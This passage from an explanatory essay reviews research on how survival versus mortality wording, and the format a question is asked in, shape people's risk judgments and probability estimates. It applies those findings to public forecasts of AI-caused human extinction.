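The first row matters most for a catastrophe forecast. Four of its eight experiments found a significant difference in this direction, and four did not. If the wording had no effect, only about one experiment in 40 would produce such a result by chance. Four in eight is far more than that, even if journals prefer to publish positive results. Some of the experiments that found no difference may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Ancker and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate and concluded that a risk seems larger to people when it is described as a 10 percent chance of disease than as a 90 percent chance of no disease.

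The reason the effect is more reliable for good events is less clear. The good events in these experiments were mostly things like a vaccine working, where the positive wording is also the usual one. Someone who reads that a vaccine is 30 percent ineffective has to work out an unfamiliar number. People are used to reading about a chance of death, so the mortality frame may not seem strange or pointed to them.

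Intentions moved in the expected direction in most of the experiments. Ancker and colleagues rated this evidence as strong, which seems generous for the treatment benefits, because their own rules cap the rating at moderate when only some findings show an effect. The exception came from an experiment by Bigman and colleagues that described the human papillomavirus vaccine as either 70 percent effective or 30 percent ineffective. Peng and colleagues cite it as showing that the positive wording made people more willing to get vaccinated. But according to Ancker and colleagues, the wording changed how effective people thought the vaccine was, not whether they intended to get it.

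The evidence that framing changes behavior is much weaker. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Framing of health information messages* that framing may have "little if any consistent effect" on what health consumers do. Across 16 studies that measured behavior, the average difference between frames was 0.06 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, first released the review in December 2011, when it covered 35 studies with 16,342 participants (Medical Xpress, 2011).

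Those 16 studies tested goal framing, which is meant to persuade people to act, so they do not directly show what happens when someone replaces "10 percent die" with "90 percent survive". The review's conclusion covers attribute framing too, but Akl and colleagues described the evidence as low to moderate in quality and thought the unexplained differences between studies could mean that framing works under some conditions. If it does, its average effect across studies could still be close to zero. The press release reported by Medical Xpress stated less cautiously that wording does not significantly influence health behavior.

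An older review, *Presenting Risk Information*, did find a small effect, also from goal framing, on whether people went for medical screening. Messages about losses raised the odds of going by a factor of 1.18. If 50 of every 100 people would go after a message about benefits, about 54 would go after one about losses, with a margin of error from just over 50 to 58.

Wording may also change what happens to patients without any decision on their part. Warnings about side effects can cause side effects, because people who expect a headache are more likely to get one or to notice it. Doctors call this the nocebo effect. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* reviewed six studies that compared warnings such as "30 percent will experience headache" with "70 percent will not". Five of them found that framing affected at least one aspect of side effects, such as how people experienced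 them or what they thought had caused them. This is fairly weak evidence, since each study could measure several such aspects. The result is still interesting because it suggests that wording may affect symptoms as well as how people rate a number.

Real decisions usually depend on much more than the wording of one number, which probably explains most of the gap between perception and behavior. The breast cancer patients in the 1989 study, for example, also had their physicians' recommendations. When someone hears a p(doom) estimate, a changed impression may affect only how they answer an opinion poll or vote.

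### Numeracy and medical training

People who are good with numbers should be able to turn a 90 percent chance of survival into a 10 percent chance of death. Psychologists call this ability numeracy, and some have proposed that highly numerate people do the conversion without being asked, so that both versions influence them. In one experiment, people rated psychology students from their exam scores, given as either the percentage of answers that were right or the percentage that were wrong. The wording had a larger effect on less numerate people.

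The British surveys found a different pattern, in which more numerate people rated the risk of dying from COVID-19 as lower, whatever the display, and were better at reporting the number they had seen. So a less numerate audience may find any percentage more alarming. Freeman and colleagues did not report whether numeracy changed the effect of survival and mortality wording. When they compared percentages with frequencies such as "10 in 1000", the difference between the two formats was about the same at every level of numeracy.

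Medical training does not seem to protect against the effect of wording. In the Geneva survey, the gap between the survival and mortality descriptions was 16.5 points for doctors and 15.1 for patients, a difference well within the margin of error. This agrees with the 1982 experiment, where physicians were at least as susceptible as patients. Doctors know much more about disease, but they can use that knowledge without converting a survival rate into a mortality rate.

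Training in statistics may help a little, although the statistics students in Milan were still affected by framing. For *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, researchers in Argentina gave medical students and residents the same questionnaire before and after teaching them about probability and sampling. Several framing effects became smaller, but attribute framing was among the hardest to remove. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice, which could have made people more careful.

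*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, a study from the University of Split in Croatia, found no framing effect among 91 first-year medical students. The students received summaries of treatments that were either "effective for 4 out of 10 people" or "ineffective for 6 out of 10 people". Medical training is unlikely to have protected them, since first-year students have had hardly any. With about 45 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the size Peng and colleagues found with similar wording.

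### Does a bare percentage show the effect?

The framing effect persists when people read a single number, so misreading cannot be the only cause. The 11 findings on good events all went in the same direction, and none depended on a list of running totals. The evidence for bad events is weaker, but four of the eight results were significant, which is hard to explain if people treat the two wordings as equal.

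The size of the effect is much less clear. Peng and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of about 0.18 that Freeman and colleagues found. Some of this difference probably comes from the context in which participants saw the number. The students in the first study read one sentence about a medicine they had never heard of. The British participants saw a scale, a range of uncertainty and notes about the data, and they already had strong opinions about COVID-19.

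Small experiments also tend to exaggerate effects, because a small study needs a large difference to reach significance and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Freeman and colleagues mention a review of risk communication in health care whose average effect was 0.38. After allowing for unpublished results, the review estimated that the true figure was probably between 0.1 and 0.2. This is a reason to give more weight to the British survey, which had far more people in each group and a preregistered analysis plan.

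A headline about a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe has features of both experiments. Like the sentence about the medicine, it usually gives one number with no scale or data, and most readers have no experience to check it against. Like COVID-19 in 2020, it concerns death, and many readers already have an opinion. A reasonable guess is that rewording it as "a 90 percent chance that we avoid catastrophe" would lower the average reader's sense of danger by between 0.1 and 0.6 standard deviations, and probably by less than 0.3. On a seven-point scale like those in the British survey, 0.3 standard deviations is about half a point.

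## What a speaker's choice of wording tells the listener

The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that reacting differently to the two wordings can be reasonable, though most researchers would call it an error because both wordings give the same facts. A patient who hears that 10 percent of patients die learns the death rate and also that the doctor chose to talk about deaths. If doctors tend to mention deaths when an operation is unusually dangerous, the patient has some reason to think that this one is, which they would not have had if the doctor had said that 90 percent survive.

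Information leakage is what a listener can infer from the speaker's choice of one frame over another. If speakers choose frames for reasons, and listeners have some sense of those reasons, then listeners can learn different things from two sentences that are true in the same circumstances.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, express this in terms of probability. Let C be a background fact that matters to the listener, such as the operation being more dangerous than most. If

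P("10% die" | C) > P("10% die" | not C)

then Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, implies that

P(C | "10% die") > P(C | "90% survive")

In words, if speakers mention deaths more often when C is true, then hearing about deaths makes C more likely.

A rational listener need not treat "10 percent die" and "90 percent survive" alike, even though the two sentences are logically equivalent. Participants in an experiment know the death rate only because somebody stated it, and "the doctor said that 10 percent die" is not equivalent to "the doctor said that 90 percent survive".

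### What makes speakers pick a frame

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested the first assumption in 2003, in *What a speaker's choice of frame reveals*. They asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. When the cup had started empty, 88 percent called it half full, according to the blog Joyful Public Speaking (2018). People were more likely to call it half empty when it had started full. With medical treatments, people were similarly more likely to state the mortality rate when it was higher than the reference point. Other participants, who only read the descriptions, could infer the reference point fairly accurately.

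Sher and McKenzie repeated the test with real objects. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. The dice were secretly weighted so that black could come up equally often on either kind. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with only 36 percent of those whose die had five. Three black rolls are more than expected from a die with one black side, but fewer than expected from a die with five.

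These percentages show how much a listener could learn from the wording. Suppose someone hears about the rolls without seeing the die and thinks both kinds of die are equally likely. If the speaker says that black came up three times out of six, the chance that black was the rare color is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent. If the speaker describes the same rolls by saying that white came up three times out of six, the chance is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 percent.

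A speaker's opinion also affects the wording. In one experiment, participants described a research team to a supervisor after reading either that it was brilliant or that it was hopeless. The share of successful projects was the same in both cases, but participants were much more likely to report it as a success rate if they had read that the team was brilliant. In the disease problem, participants read complete descriptions of both programs, chose one, and then described both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81 percent described that program by the number of people saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble.

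The relative size of the two groups also affects which one a speaker mentions. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (Pander Maat et al., 2021) describes a tendency to name the part that has grown and a separate tendency to name the larger part. These can conflict when the risk of death is 10 percent, because that risk may have risen even though most people survive. A speaker who follows size will say that 90 percent survive, so a speaker who mentions the 10 percent presumably does so because something made the deaths stand out.

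### Do listeners notice?

Listeners seem to infer a cup's earlier state from how a speaker describes it. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass of water and an empty one. In what was presented as a warm-up, they asked some participants to pour water from one to the other and place "a half-full cup" on a marked square. They asked others for "a half-empty cup", and this group was more likely to choose the glass that had started full. The same happened with cups that were one-quarter or three-quarters full. Questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment, so they seem to have drawn the inference without thinking about it.

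Even if listeners draw these inferences, something else could be causing the framing effect. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual rival explanation, that "75 percent lean" beef sounds better than "25 percent fat" because "lean" has pleasant associations. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tried to isolate the effect of inference. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting a high school basketball player who, in an unusual season, either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots.

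One group rated the player. Another group read the same sentence but estimated how well a typical player shoots. The researchers then gave each estimate to a new participant, who also read that the player had made 40 percent of shots and missed 60 percent. Everyone in this last group read the same description of the player, so only the estimates could differ.

| Task | Wording: made 40% | Wording: missed 60% |
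|---|---|---|
| Rate the player from 0 to 10 | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimate the share of shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% |
| Rate the player from 0 to 10, given both wordings and someone else's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

In the bottom row, the columns refer to the wording that the person who made the estimate had read. The inherited estimates alone produced a framing effect of 0.40 standard deviations, about half the 0.81 that the wording itself produced. Leong and colleagues could not show that the two effects differed in size, but with only 60 to 70 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference.

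The design shows that inference can produce a framing effect, but not that it usually does, because the researchers explicitly asked people to think about typical players and then gave those answers to other people as background facts. Someone who just rates a player may never consider what is typical.

If people use the wording to guess what is normal, those who already know what is normal should react to it less. To test this, the researchers' second experiment gave 364 people recruited online a quiz about professional basketball. It also asked them to rate a player described as either making 60 percent or missing 40 percent of his free throws, which is very poor for a professional. The estimated gap in ratings between the two wordings was 2.27 points on the ten-point scale among people who got every quiz question wrong, and 0.56 among those who got all six right.

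The same people also rated a treatment after being told either that 85 percent of patients survive at least five years or that 15 percent die within five years. The two wordings produced ratings about 2.4 points apart, whether or not people knew anything about basketball, so the experts were not simply better at ignoring wording.

This is decent but not conclusive evidence for the leakage account. An unplanned analysis found the expected pattern only among women, because the men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge. Other theories could also explain the result. For example, if pleasant associations are one influence among several, they should matter less to people who have a lot of other information.

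The account suggests that wording mattered less for COVID-19 risks than for an unfamiliar medicine because only the British participants already had an idea of what was normal. It also explains why wording affects doctors too, since they can know a lot about medicine without knowing the typical death rate for the treatment they are asked about. AI forecasts have no typical figure, so listeners can easily read something into their wording.

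### When somebody else picked the words

In most framing experiments, researchers choose the wording at random, so it carries no information about the treatment. Participants usually don't know this, and they draw conclusions about the treatment from the wording as they would with a doctor. Their inference is reasonable but wrong. Telling participants that the wording was random would be a useful test, because it should remove this inference but leave any effect of pleasant or unpleasant words.

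The wording of a headline is a poor guide to the forecaster's attitude. The forecaster gives a number, perhaps in answer to a question that already mentioned extinction, and then a reporter and a headline writer may each reword the forecast. The final wording may reflect what fits the space or attracts readers.

Speakers may also choose a frame to persuade. When Sher and McKenzie asked participants to promote the sure program in the disease problem, the participants were more likely to describe both programs by the number of people saved than when asked to promote the gamble. A listener who knows that a speaker has an agenda can still learn from the wording, but mostly about what the speaker wants.

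Some framing effects remain even when listeners have little left to infer from the wording. The doctors in the Geneva survey saw results for both the new drug and the old one, so they did not need to guess what a normal result was, yet the wording still changed their answers. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leakage justifies the direction of attribute framing effects. They say they do not know whether it matters much in risky choices such as the disease problem.

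### Numbers that mean "at least"

Listeners can also disagree about which quantities a number covers. If you need 20 dollars and a friend says "I have 20 dollars", you take her to mean at least 20, so you won't feel misled if she has 25.

The psychologist David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that many people read the numbers in the disease problem as minimums. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200 and "400 people will die" means at least 400, the first program saves 200 or more people and the second saves 200 or fewer. It would then be sensible to prefer the sure program only when it is described in terms of survival.

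Mandel tested this on 147 people, using a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After they had chosen, he asked whether they had taken the number in the sure option to mean "at least", "exactly" or "at most". Sixty-four percent said "at least", and the framing effect appeared among them but not among those who had read the number as exact. Seventy-six percent of participants had chosen the option that was better under their own reading of the numbers. However, because people gave their readings after choosing, some may have settled on "at least" to justify their choice.

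Mandel also predicted that adding the word "exactly" would remove the effect. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied on their blog, Data Colada, that the effect remained when they added it, and Mandel published a response in 2020. Mentioning both the people saved and the people not saved seems more effective at removing the effect. According to DeKay (2024), it often disappears when the sure option states that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not.

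The effect persisted when the word "exactly" was added, but it often disappeared when the description was fuller. In the disease problem, the unstated half of the outcome therefore probably matters more than the loose reading of the number.

An "at least" reading does not automatically excuse the listener either. *Rationalising Framing Effects* argues that people should read a number as a minimum only if it means that in context. If the speaker meant exactly 200, a listener who heard "at least 200" chose sensibly given that reading but misunderstood the program.

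### How a lower bound turns into an upper bound

This matters for a number that already has a bound, as in the public estimates of "more than 10 percent". If d is the chance of catastrophe, d > 0.10 means the same as 1 − d < 0.90, so "a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe" becomes "a less than 90 percent chance of survival".

| What the listener understands | Chance of death | Chance of survival |
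|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent die | Above 10% | Below 90% |
| Less than 90 percent survive | Above 10% | Below 90% |
| Exactly 90 percent survive | 10% | 90% |
| At least 90 percent survive | 10% or lower | 90% or higher |

Suppose a writer turns "more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies" into "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives". Dropping "more than" already makes the estimate more optimistic. If a reader then takes 90 percent as a minimum, they will believe that the risk is at most 10 percent, when the forecaster said it was more than 10 percent.

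It is unclear how often this would happen. Mandel's participants read about numbers of people, not the probability of one event, and most people who hear of a 90 percent chance of rain probably take it to mean roughly 90. But readers can be misled even if they don't take "90 percent" to mean "at least 90 percent". A forecaster who puts the risk at 40 percent can truthfully say "more than 10 percent", but restating that as "a 90 percent chance of survival" would be false even as an approximation, because the forecaster puts the chance of survival at 60 percent.

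### Is responding to the frame irrational?

Under the invariance principle, framing effects are irrational by definition. Sher and McKenzie think the principle should apply only to descriptions that are information equivalent, meaning that a listener could learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. By that standard, many attribute framing effects do not violate the principle.

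McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, also distinguish between an error, which is breaking a rational norm in an artificial experiment, and a mistake, which is doing badly in ordinary life. An error need not imply a mistake. Treating a doctor's wording as a hint could serve patients well for years and still look like an error in a laboratory where a computer picks the words.

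The defense is persuasive when the listener knows little, the speaker knows more, and the speaker chose the words freely. It is much weaker when the words come from an advertiser, and it does not cover the Geneva doctors, who had the comparison in front of them. It also doesn't show that people react by the right amount, since a listener who is right to worry a little more on hearing about deaths may still worry far too much.

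People who hear both sides also seem unsure. In *Are framing effects reasonable*, participants rated ground beef described by its fat or its lean content, then read arguments for treating the two descriptions alike and from information leakage. Afterward, they considered it slightly more reasonable to rate the beef differently depending on the description, but they were also more likely to give it the same rating themselves.

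### What "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives" suggests

No one seems to have tested what listeners infer about a speaker who states the probability of a catastrophe as a chance of survival rather than a chance of death, so any answer has to be inferred from experiments on cups, dice and medical treatments.

People normally take it for granted that humanity will survive. Compared with that expectation, a 10 percent chance of extinction is enormous, so a speaker who expects survival should find it natural to mention extinction. A speaker who instead mentions the 90 percent chance of survival seems to be comparing it with a worse expectation, perhaps because they have been talking to people who put the risk at 50 percent. A listener could reasonably conclude that the speaker considers 90 percent good news.

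The sentence might also alarm someone who had never thought about the subject. We don't usually give the odds that a friend will survive the weekend unless the friend is in danger, so giving odds on humanity's survival implies it is in doubt.

The name p(doom) also complicates the inference, because it leads most people who give an estimate to talk about doom whether or not they are especially worried. Suppose, for illustration, that there are equal numbers of worried and relaxed forecasters, and that 95 percent of the worried ones and 80 percent of the relaxed ones use the mortality frame. A listener who hears a forecaster use that frame should then raise the probability that she is worried only from 50 to 54 percent, while a listener who hears the survival frame should lower it to 20 percent. A worried forecaster who switched to the survival frame to avoid sounding alarmist could therefore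 mislead listeners about how worried she is.

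## Asking people for a chance of survival or a chance of death

Most of the experiments so far tested how people react to a number they were given. But a forecast usually begins as an answer to a question, and the frame of the question can change the answer. Asking for a p(doom) elicits a probability (asks a person to state one) in the mortality frame, so the wording may have shaped the forecaster's number before a journalist reports it.

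### Living to 85 or dying by 85

Life expectancy is a convenient subject for testing this because almost everyone has some idea of how long they will live. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 2,300 people in three studies. Half estimated their chance of living to a certain age or beyond (the survival frame), and the other half estimated their chance of dying at that age or younger (the mortality frame). Only a few people in a hundred die at exactly that age and so fit both descriptions, so the two answers should add up to roughly 100 percent.

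The first study had 1,444 American participants aged 18 to 83, according to the Alliance for Lifetime Income's *New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (2022), a summary for financial advisers. In the survival frame, people on average gave themselves a 55 percent chance of being alive at 85. In the mortality frame, they gave themselves a 68 percent chance of being dead, which implies a 32 percent chance of being alive. The second study, with 514 people aged 45 to 65, produced almost the same gap (52 percent against 30).

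In *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (2017), Comerford and Robinson asked people about several ages. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and took life expectancy to be the age at which the person had an even chance of being dead. On average, life expectancy was between 7.38 and 9.17 years longer, depending on the study, when people were asked for a chance of survival than when they were asked for a chance of death. That is about as large as the difference for health in the second study, where people who said they were in good health expected to live about 7.5 years longer than otherwise similar people.

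Payne and colleagues suspected that the question affects which thoughts come to mind. Few people have an estimate of their life expectancy in memory, so they form one by asking themselves smaller questions. If the survey asks about living to 85, they start with reasons they might live that long, and then think of fewer reasons they might not. Suzanne Shu, one of the researchers, told UCLA that people who are asked about dying start thinking about their high cholesterol or a mother who died young.

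The third study tested this idea. Participants listed their thoughts about living to 85 or dying by 85, then gave their estimates. Afterward, they labeled each thought as about life, death or neither, and as positive, negative or neutral. People in the survival frame listed more thoughts about living and fewer about dying, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Life Expectancy Predictions*, and those with more positive thoughts gave higher chances of being alive. The estimated chance of being alive at 85 was 57 percent in the survival frame and 33 percent in the mortality frame.

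Since the researchers assigned the frames at random, the wording must have changed what people thought about. It is less certain that those thoughts changed the estimates, because someone who already expects a long life will also have more positive thoughts about it. Even if they did, they may not account for the whole gap. Information leakage seems a less likely explanation here than in the medical experiments, since people can learn very little about their own health from a survey company's choice of words.

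Half of the people in the second study also said how likely they were to buy an annuity, which pays a regular income for life. The average answer was 33 percent, and the most common answer was zero. People who expected to live longer were more interested, and this connection was stronger in the survival frame. The frame may therefore affect both how long people expect to live and how much weight they give that estimate.

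### Repeating the experiment in other countries

Teppa, Thorp and Bateman (2015), in *Family, friends and framing*, ran a similar experiment with 2,123 Dutch and 2,178 Australian adults, who rated their chance of survival or death for various ages from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). For age 85, the Dutch averaged 5.18 when asked about survival and 3.75 when asked about death, after conversion to the same scale. The Australians averaged 5.99 and 3.46. The effect was stronger among younger people.

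The researchers then told some participants how long people born in the same year could expect to live, or how long a parent or grandparent had lived compared with others of that generation. This information is relevant to life expectancy, but the Dutch participants who were asked for their chance of survival changed their ratings by less than half a point, usually downward. The wording of the question had changed the ratings for age 85 by about 1.4 points.

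*Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* (Delavande, Lee and Menon, 2017) tested the effect in face-to-face interviews with older people in four Indian states, many of whom had never been to school. Interviewers gave each person ten beans, each standing for one chance in ten, and asked them to put some on a plate. Of the 467 participants aged 45 or over, 239 used the beans to show their chance of dying within one, five and ten years, and the other 228 showed their chance of still being alive.

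After the researchers converted all the answers to chances of survival, the one-year averages were 67 percent in the survival frame and 64 percent in the mortality frame, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At five years they were 65 and 58 percent, and at ten years 61 and 50 percent. After the researchers allowed for age, education, health and other characteristics, only the ten-year gap was clear, at about 12 points. They suggest that wording matters more when people are less certain, and nobody can be very certain about the next ten years. If so, a question about human extinction by 2100 should be especially sensitive to its frame.

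### Answers that add up to more than 100

A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100 percent, so researchers can check whether answers are coherent without knowing the true chances. The table shows the sum of the average chance of living given by one group and the average chance of dying given by the other.

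| Study | Event | Chance of living, survival frame | Chance of dying, mortality frame | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, study 1 | Alive or dead at 85 | 55% | 68% | 123% |
| United States, study 2 | Alive or dead at 85 | 52% | 70% | 122% |
| United States, study 3 | Alive or dead at 85 | 57% | 67% | 124% |
| Netherlands | Alive or dead at 85 | 51.8% | 62.5% | 114.3% |
| Australia | Alive or dead at 85 | 59.9% | 65.4% | 125.3% |
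| India | Alive or dead in 1 year | 67% | 36% | 103% |
| India | Alive or dead in 5 years | 65% | 42% | 107% |
| India | Alive or dead in 10 years | 61% | 50% | 111% |

The sums of the survival and death estimates are all above 100. They should be close to 100, because the researchers assigned people to the frames at random, so the groups should have had similar expectations. People seem to overestimate whichever event the question names. Nobody in these comparisons answered both questions, so the sums do not show that any one person was incoherent.

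The chances people give for living and for dying add up to more than 100 percent only if people shift their answers toward the event in the question. Comerford and Robinson give the example of a woman who believes she has a 15 percent chance of being alive at some age and always reports 5 points too many. Asked about living, she says 20 percent. Asked about dying, she says 90 percent instead of 85, which leaves only a 10 percent chance of being alive. Ordinary caution would not have this effect. Someone who believes she has a 90 percent chance of being alive in ten years but dislikes extreme answers might say 80 percent. The same caution would turn her 10 percent chance of dying into 20 percent, and the two answers would still add up to 100.

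Rounding could produce a similar shift. Comerford and Robinson surveyed British adults, and 21 of those under 65 gave answers that implied they were certain to reach 65. Eighteen of them had put their chance of living to 65 at 100 percent, and only three had put their chance of dying by then at 0 percent. People asked about living also used round numbers more often, while people asked about dying contradicted themselves more often. Of the 28 participants whose answers implied a better chance of being alive at an older age than at a younger one, 24 had been asked about dying.

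Some answers may not be probabilities. In 2006, 23 percent of people who answered the question in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, said they had a 50 percent chance of living to 75. When interviewers followed up, only 37 percent of these people said they were as likely to die before 75 as after. Many of the others may have meant that they did not know.

The Indian interviewers tested coherence more directly by asking the same person about both sides of an event. Participants chose beans to show their chance of winning a game of Ludo, a board game, and then their chance of losing. Of the 423 people who answered, only 35 percent used ten beans in total, and about half came within one bean of ten. Ludo can have up to four players, and someone who finishes second might not think of that as losing, which could explain some of the wrong totals. Participants found it easier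 to follow the rule that an event can't be less likely over a longer period. At first, 21 percent said they were more likely to go to the market within two days than within two weeks, but after an explanation only 20 of 447 people still said so.

For rare events, a gap of a few points can be large compared with the probability itself. The closest case in these surveys is living to 100. The Dutch participants put their chances at about 13 percent in the survival frame and 9 percent in the mortality frame, a much smaller gap than for living to 85. The Australians put theirs at 26 and 13 percent, so the survival frame doubled the estimate. Comerford and Robinson also cite experiments by Mandel (2005) and Yamagishi (2002) as evidence that focusing on one of two possible outcomes makes it seem more likely.

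P(doom) is the probability of the unlikely outcome, human extinction. If the Australian ratio applied here, someone who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction might have given a 95 percent chance of survival if asked about survival instead, which implies only a 5 percent risk of extinction. This is a guess, since people know far more about living to 100 than about the end of humanity.

### Stating an age instead of a percentage

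The effect depends on people answering in probabilities. Comerford and Robinson asked some of their British participants for percentages and got the usual result, with estimated life expectancy about six or seven years shorter in the mortality frame. Others stated the age they would live to or the age they would die by. For them the effect reversed, and estimated life expectancy was three years longer in the mortality frame. The effect also reversed in a nationally representative British survey, where people who stated an age they would die by gave an average of 83.5 years and those who stated an age they would live to gave an average of 81.7.

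Comerford and Robinson are not certain why this happened, but they suggest that people may apply a stricter standard when choosing which ages to include than when choosing which to rule out. It may also matter that "live to 80" sounds like a minimum and "die by 85" sounds like a deadline, much as some readers of the disease problem take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Someone who expects to die in her early eighties could give both answers without contradicting herself.

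Teppa and colleagues also asked participants for the age they thought they were equally likely to outlive or not. The Dutch averages were nearly identical in the two frames (78.25 and 78.07 years), while the Australians gave an age 1.9 years higher in the survival frame. The Dutch seemed less certain in the mortality frame, where the range they were 80 percent sure about was almost four years wider. The Australians showed no reliable difference in certainty, but there were hints in the British COVID-19 survey that framing affected how certain a risk looked.

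The type of answer people are asked for can shift an estimate even when the frame stays the same. In *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016) found that average life expectancy in a representative Dutch sample was 83.6 years when calculated from survival probabilities but 80.2 years when people stated an age. People nearly always give p(doom) as a percentage, and the frame has had its most consistent effect on percentage answers.

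### Which frame gives better answers?

Neither frame is always more accurate. In the American studies, people tended to underestimate their chances of reaching ages below 80 and overestimate their chances of reaching older ones, compared with official statistics. Each frame was more accurate where it offset these errors, so the survival frame was closer to the truth for the younger ages and the mortality frame for the older ones. In India, official life tables implied an average ten-year survival rate of 68 percent, and people were too pessimistic in both frames but less so in the survival frame.

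Researchers have no life tables for a particular patient in intensive care, but they can wait to see who survives. Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, followed 118 patients at a hospital in São Paulo, 45 of whom died there. Within two days of each patient's admission, the researchers asked a relative or other representative and three doctors with different levels of experience either how likely the patient was to survive the hospital stay or how likely the patient was to die during it, choosing the wording at random for each patient.

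They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who survived had received a more hopeful prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Perfect predictions would give an AUC of 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Who made the prediction | AUC, survival frame | AUC, mortality frame |
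|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other representatives | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Intensive care fellows | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Senior intensive care doctors | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Relatives predicted better than chance when asked about survival, but not reliably better when asked about death. Doctors predicted better than chance with either wording. Carneiro and colleagues concluded that the wording affected the relatives' accuracy but not the doctors'.

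The evidence for an effect on relatives is weaker than it sounds. The margin of error for their AUC runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in the survival frame and from 0.42 to 0.69 in the mortality frame, so the two overlap considerably. A rough calculation from these ranges suggests that a gap of 0.13 or more would appear about one time in six even if the wording made no difference. Only the survival-frame result is significant, but that does not mean the difference between the two is.

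Unlike the gap in life expectancy, the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would have stayed the same if every relative in the mortality frame had added 10 points to the risk of death. A lower AUC would mean that the mortality frame made relatives worse at telling which patients were in more danger. One possible reason is that many of them gave the most hopeful answer, a 100 percent chance of survival or a 0 percent chance of death, and identical answers don't distinguish one patient from another.

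The doctors' results are somewhat encouraging for expert forecasts because they show that experience with similar cases may keep a question's wording from swaying people's judgment. AI experts have no similar cases to learn from, so they may be more like the relatives, who care a great deal about the outcome and have never had to predict one like it.

### Extinction as a percentage or as "1 in X"

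The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, found a far larger effect when it asked the public about human extinction. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI. (Half of the participants gave a higher number than the median and half gave a lower one.)

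In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance. It first gave them ten examples, including the chance that a coin lands on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

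| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Percentage answer is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

This experiment varied the scale of the answer, but both questions were about extinction, so it cannot show whether people would give a different risk if they estimated the chance that humanity survives. Only the second question came with examples. Seeing several very small probabilities could have lowered the answers, and so could the "1 in X" format, which people mostly know from lotteries and freak accidents. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same examples as percentages, such as about 0.0003 percent for death by lightning.

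The percentage answers may be no more accurate. Many people think of percentages as whole numbers, so they may write 1 or 2 percent to mean "possible but extremely unlikely" rather than a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 50. The survival frame would not solve this problem. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 15 million would have to write that humanity has about a 99.99999 percent chance of surviving. Writing 99 percent instead would overstate the risk by a factor of 150,000.

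Next to that, doubling an estimate by changing the frame is a small effect. But the comparison may only apply to people who have not thought much about the subject. The institute also asked specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, for percentages. Their median estimates for extinction caused by AI were 3 percent and 0.38 percent, respectively. The follow-up covered only the public, so it is unknown how far the specialists' estimates would have moved. Specialists probably had firmer opinions beforehand, and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, but even a much smaller shift could matter. If the "1 in X" question had reduced the specialists' estimate by only a factor of 100, it would have been about 1 in 3,300.

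## Two tests on large-scale catastrophe: extinction budgets and climate forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the scale on which people gave their estimates but always asked about the chance of extinction. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, described extinction risks in both frames. They asked Americans to play the director of an organization that tries to prevent human extinction and to divide $100 million among three projects, each aimed at a different disaster, to minimize the chance that any of the disasters would happen.

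### Why survival chances multiply

Humanity survives only if it escapes all three disasters. If the disasters are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. For example, a 90 percent chance of escaping one disaster and an 80 percent chance of escaping another give a 72 percent chance of escaping both.

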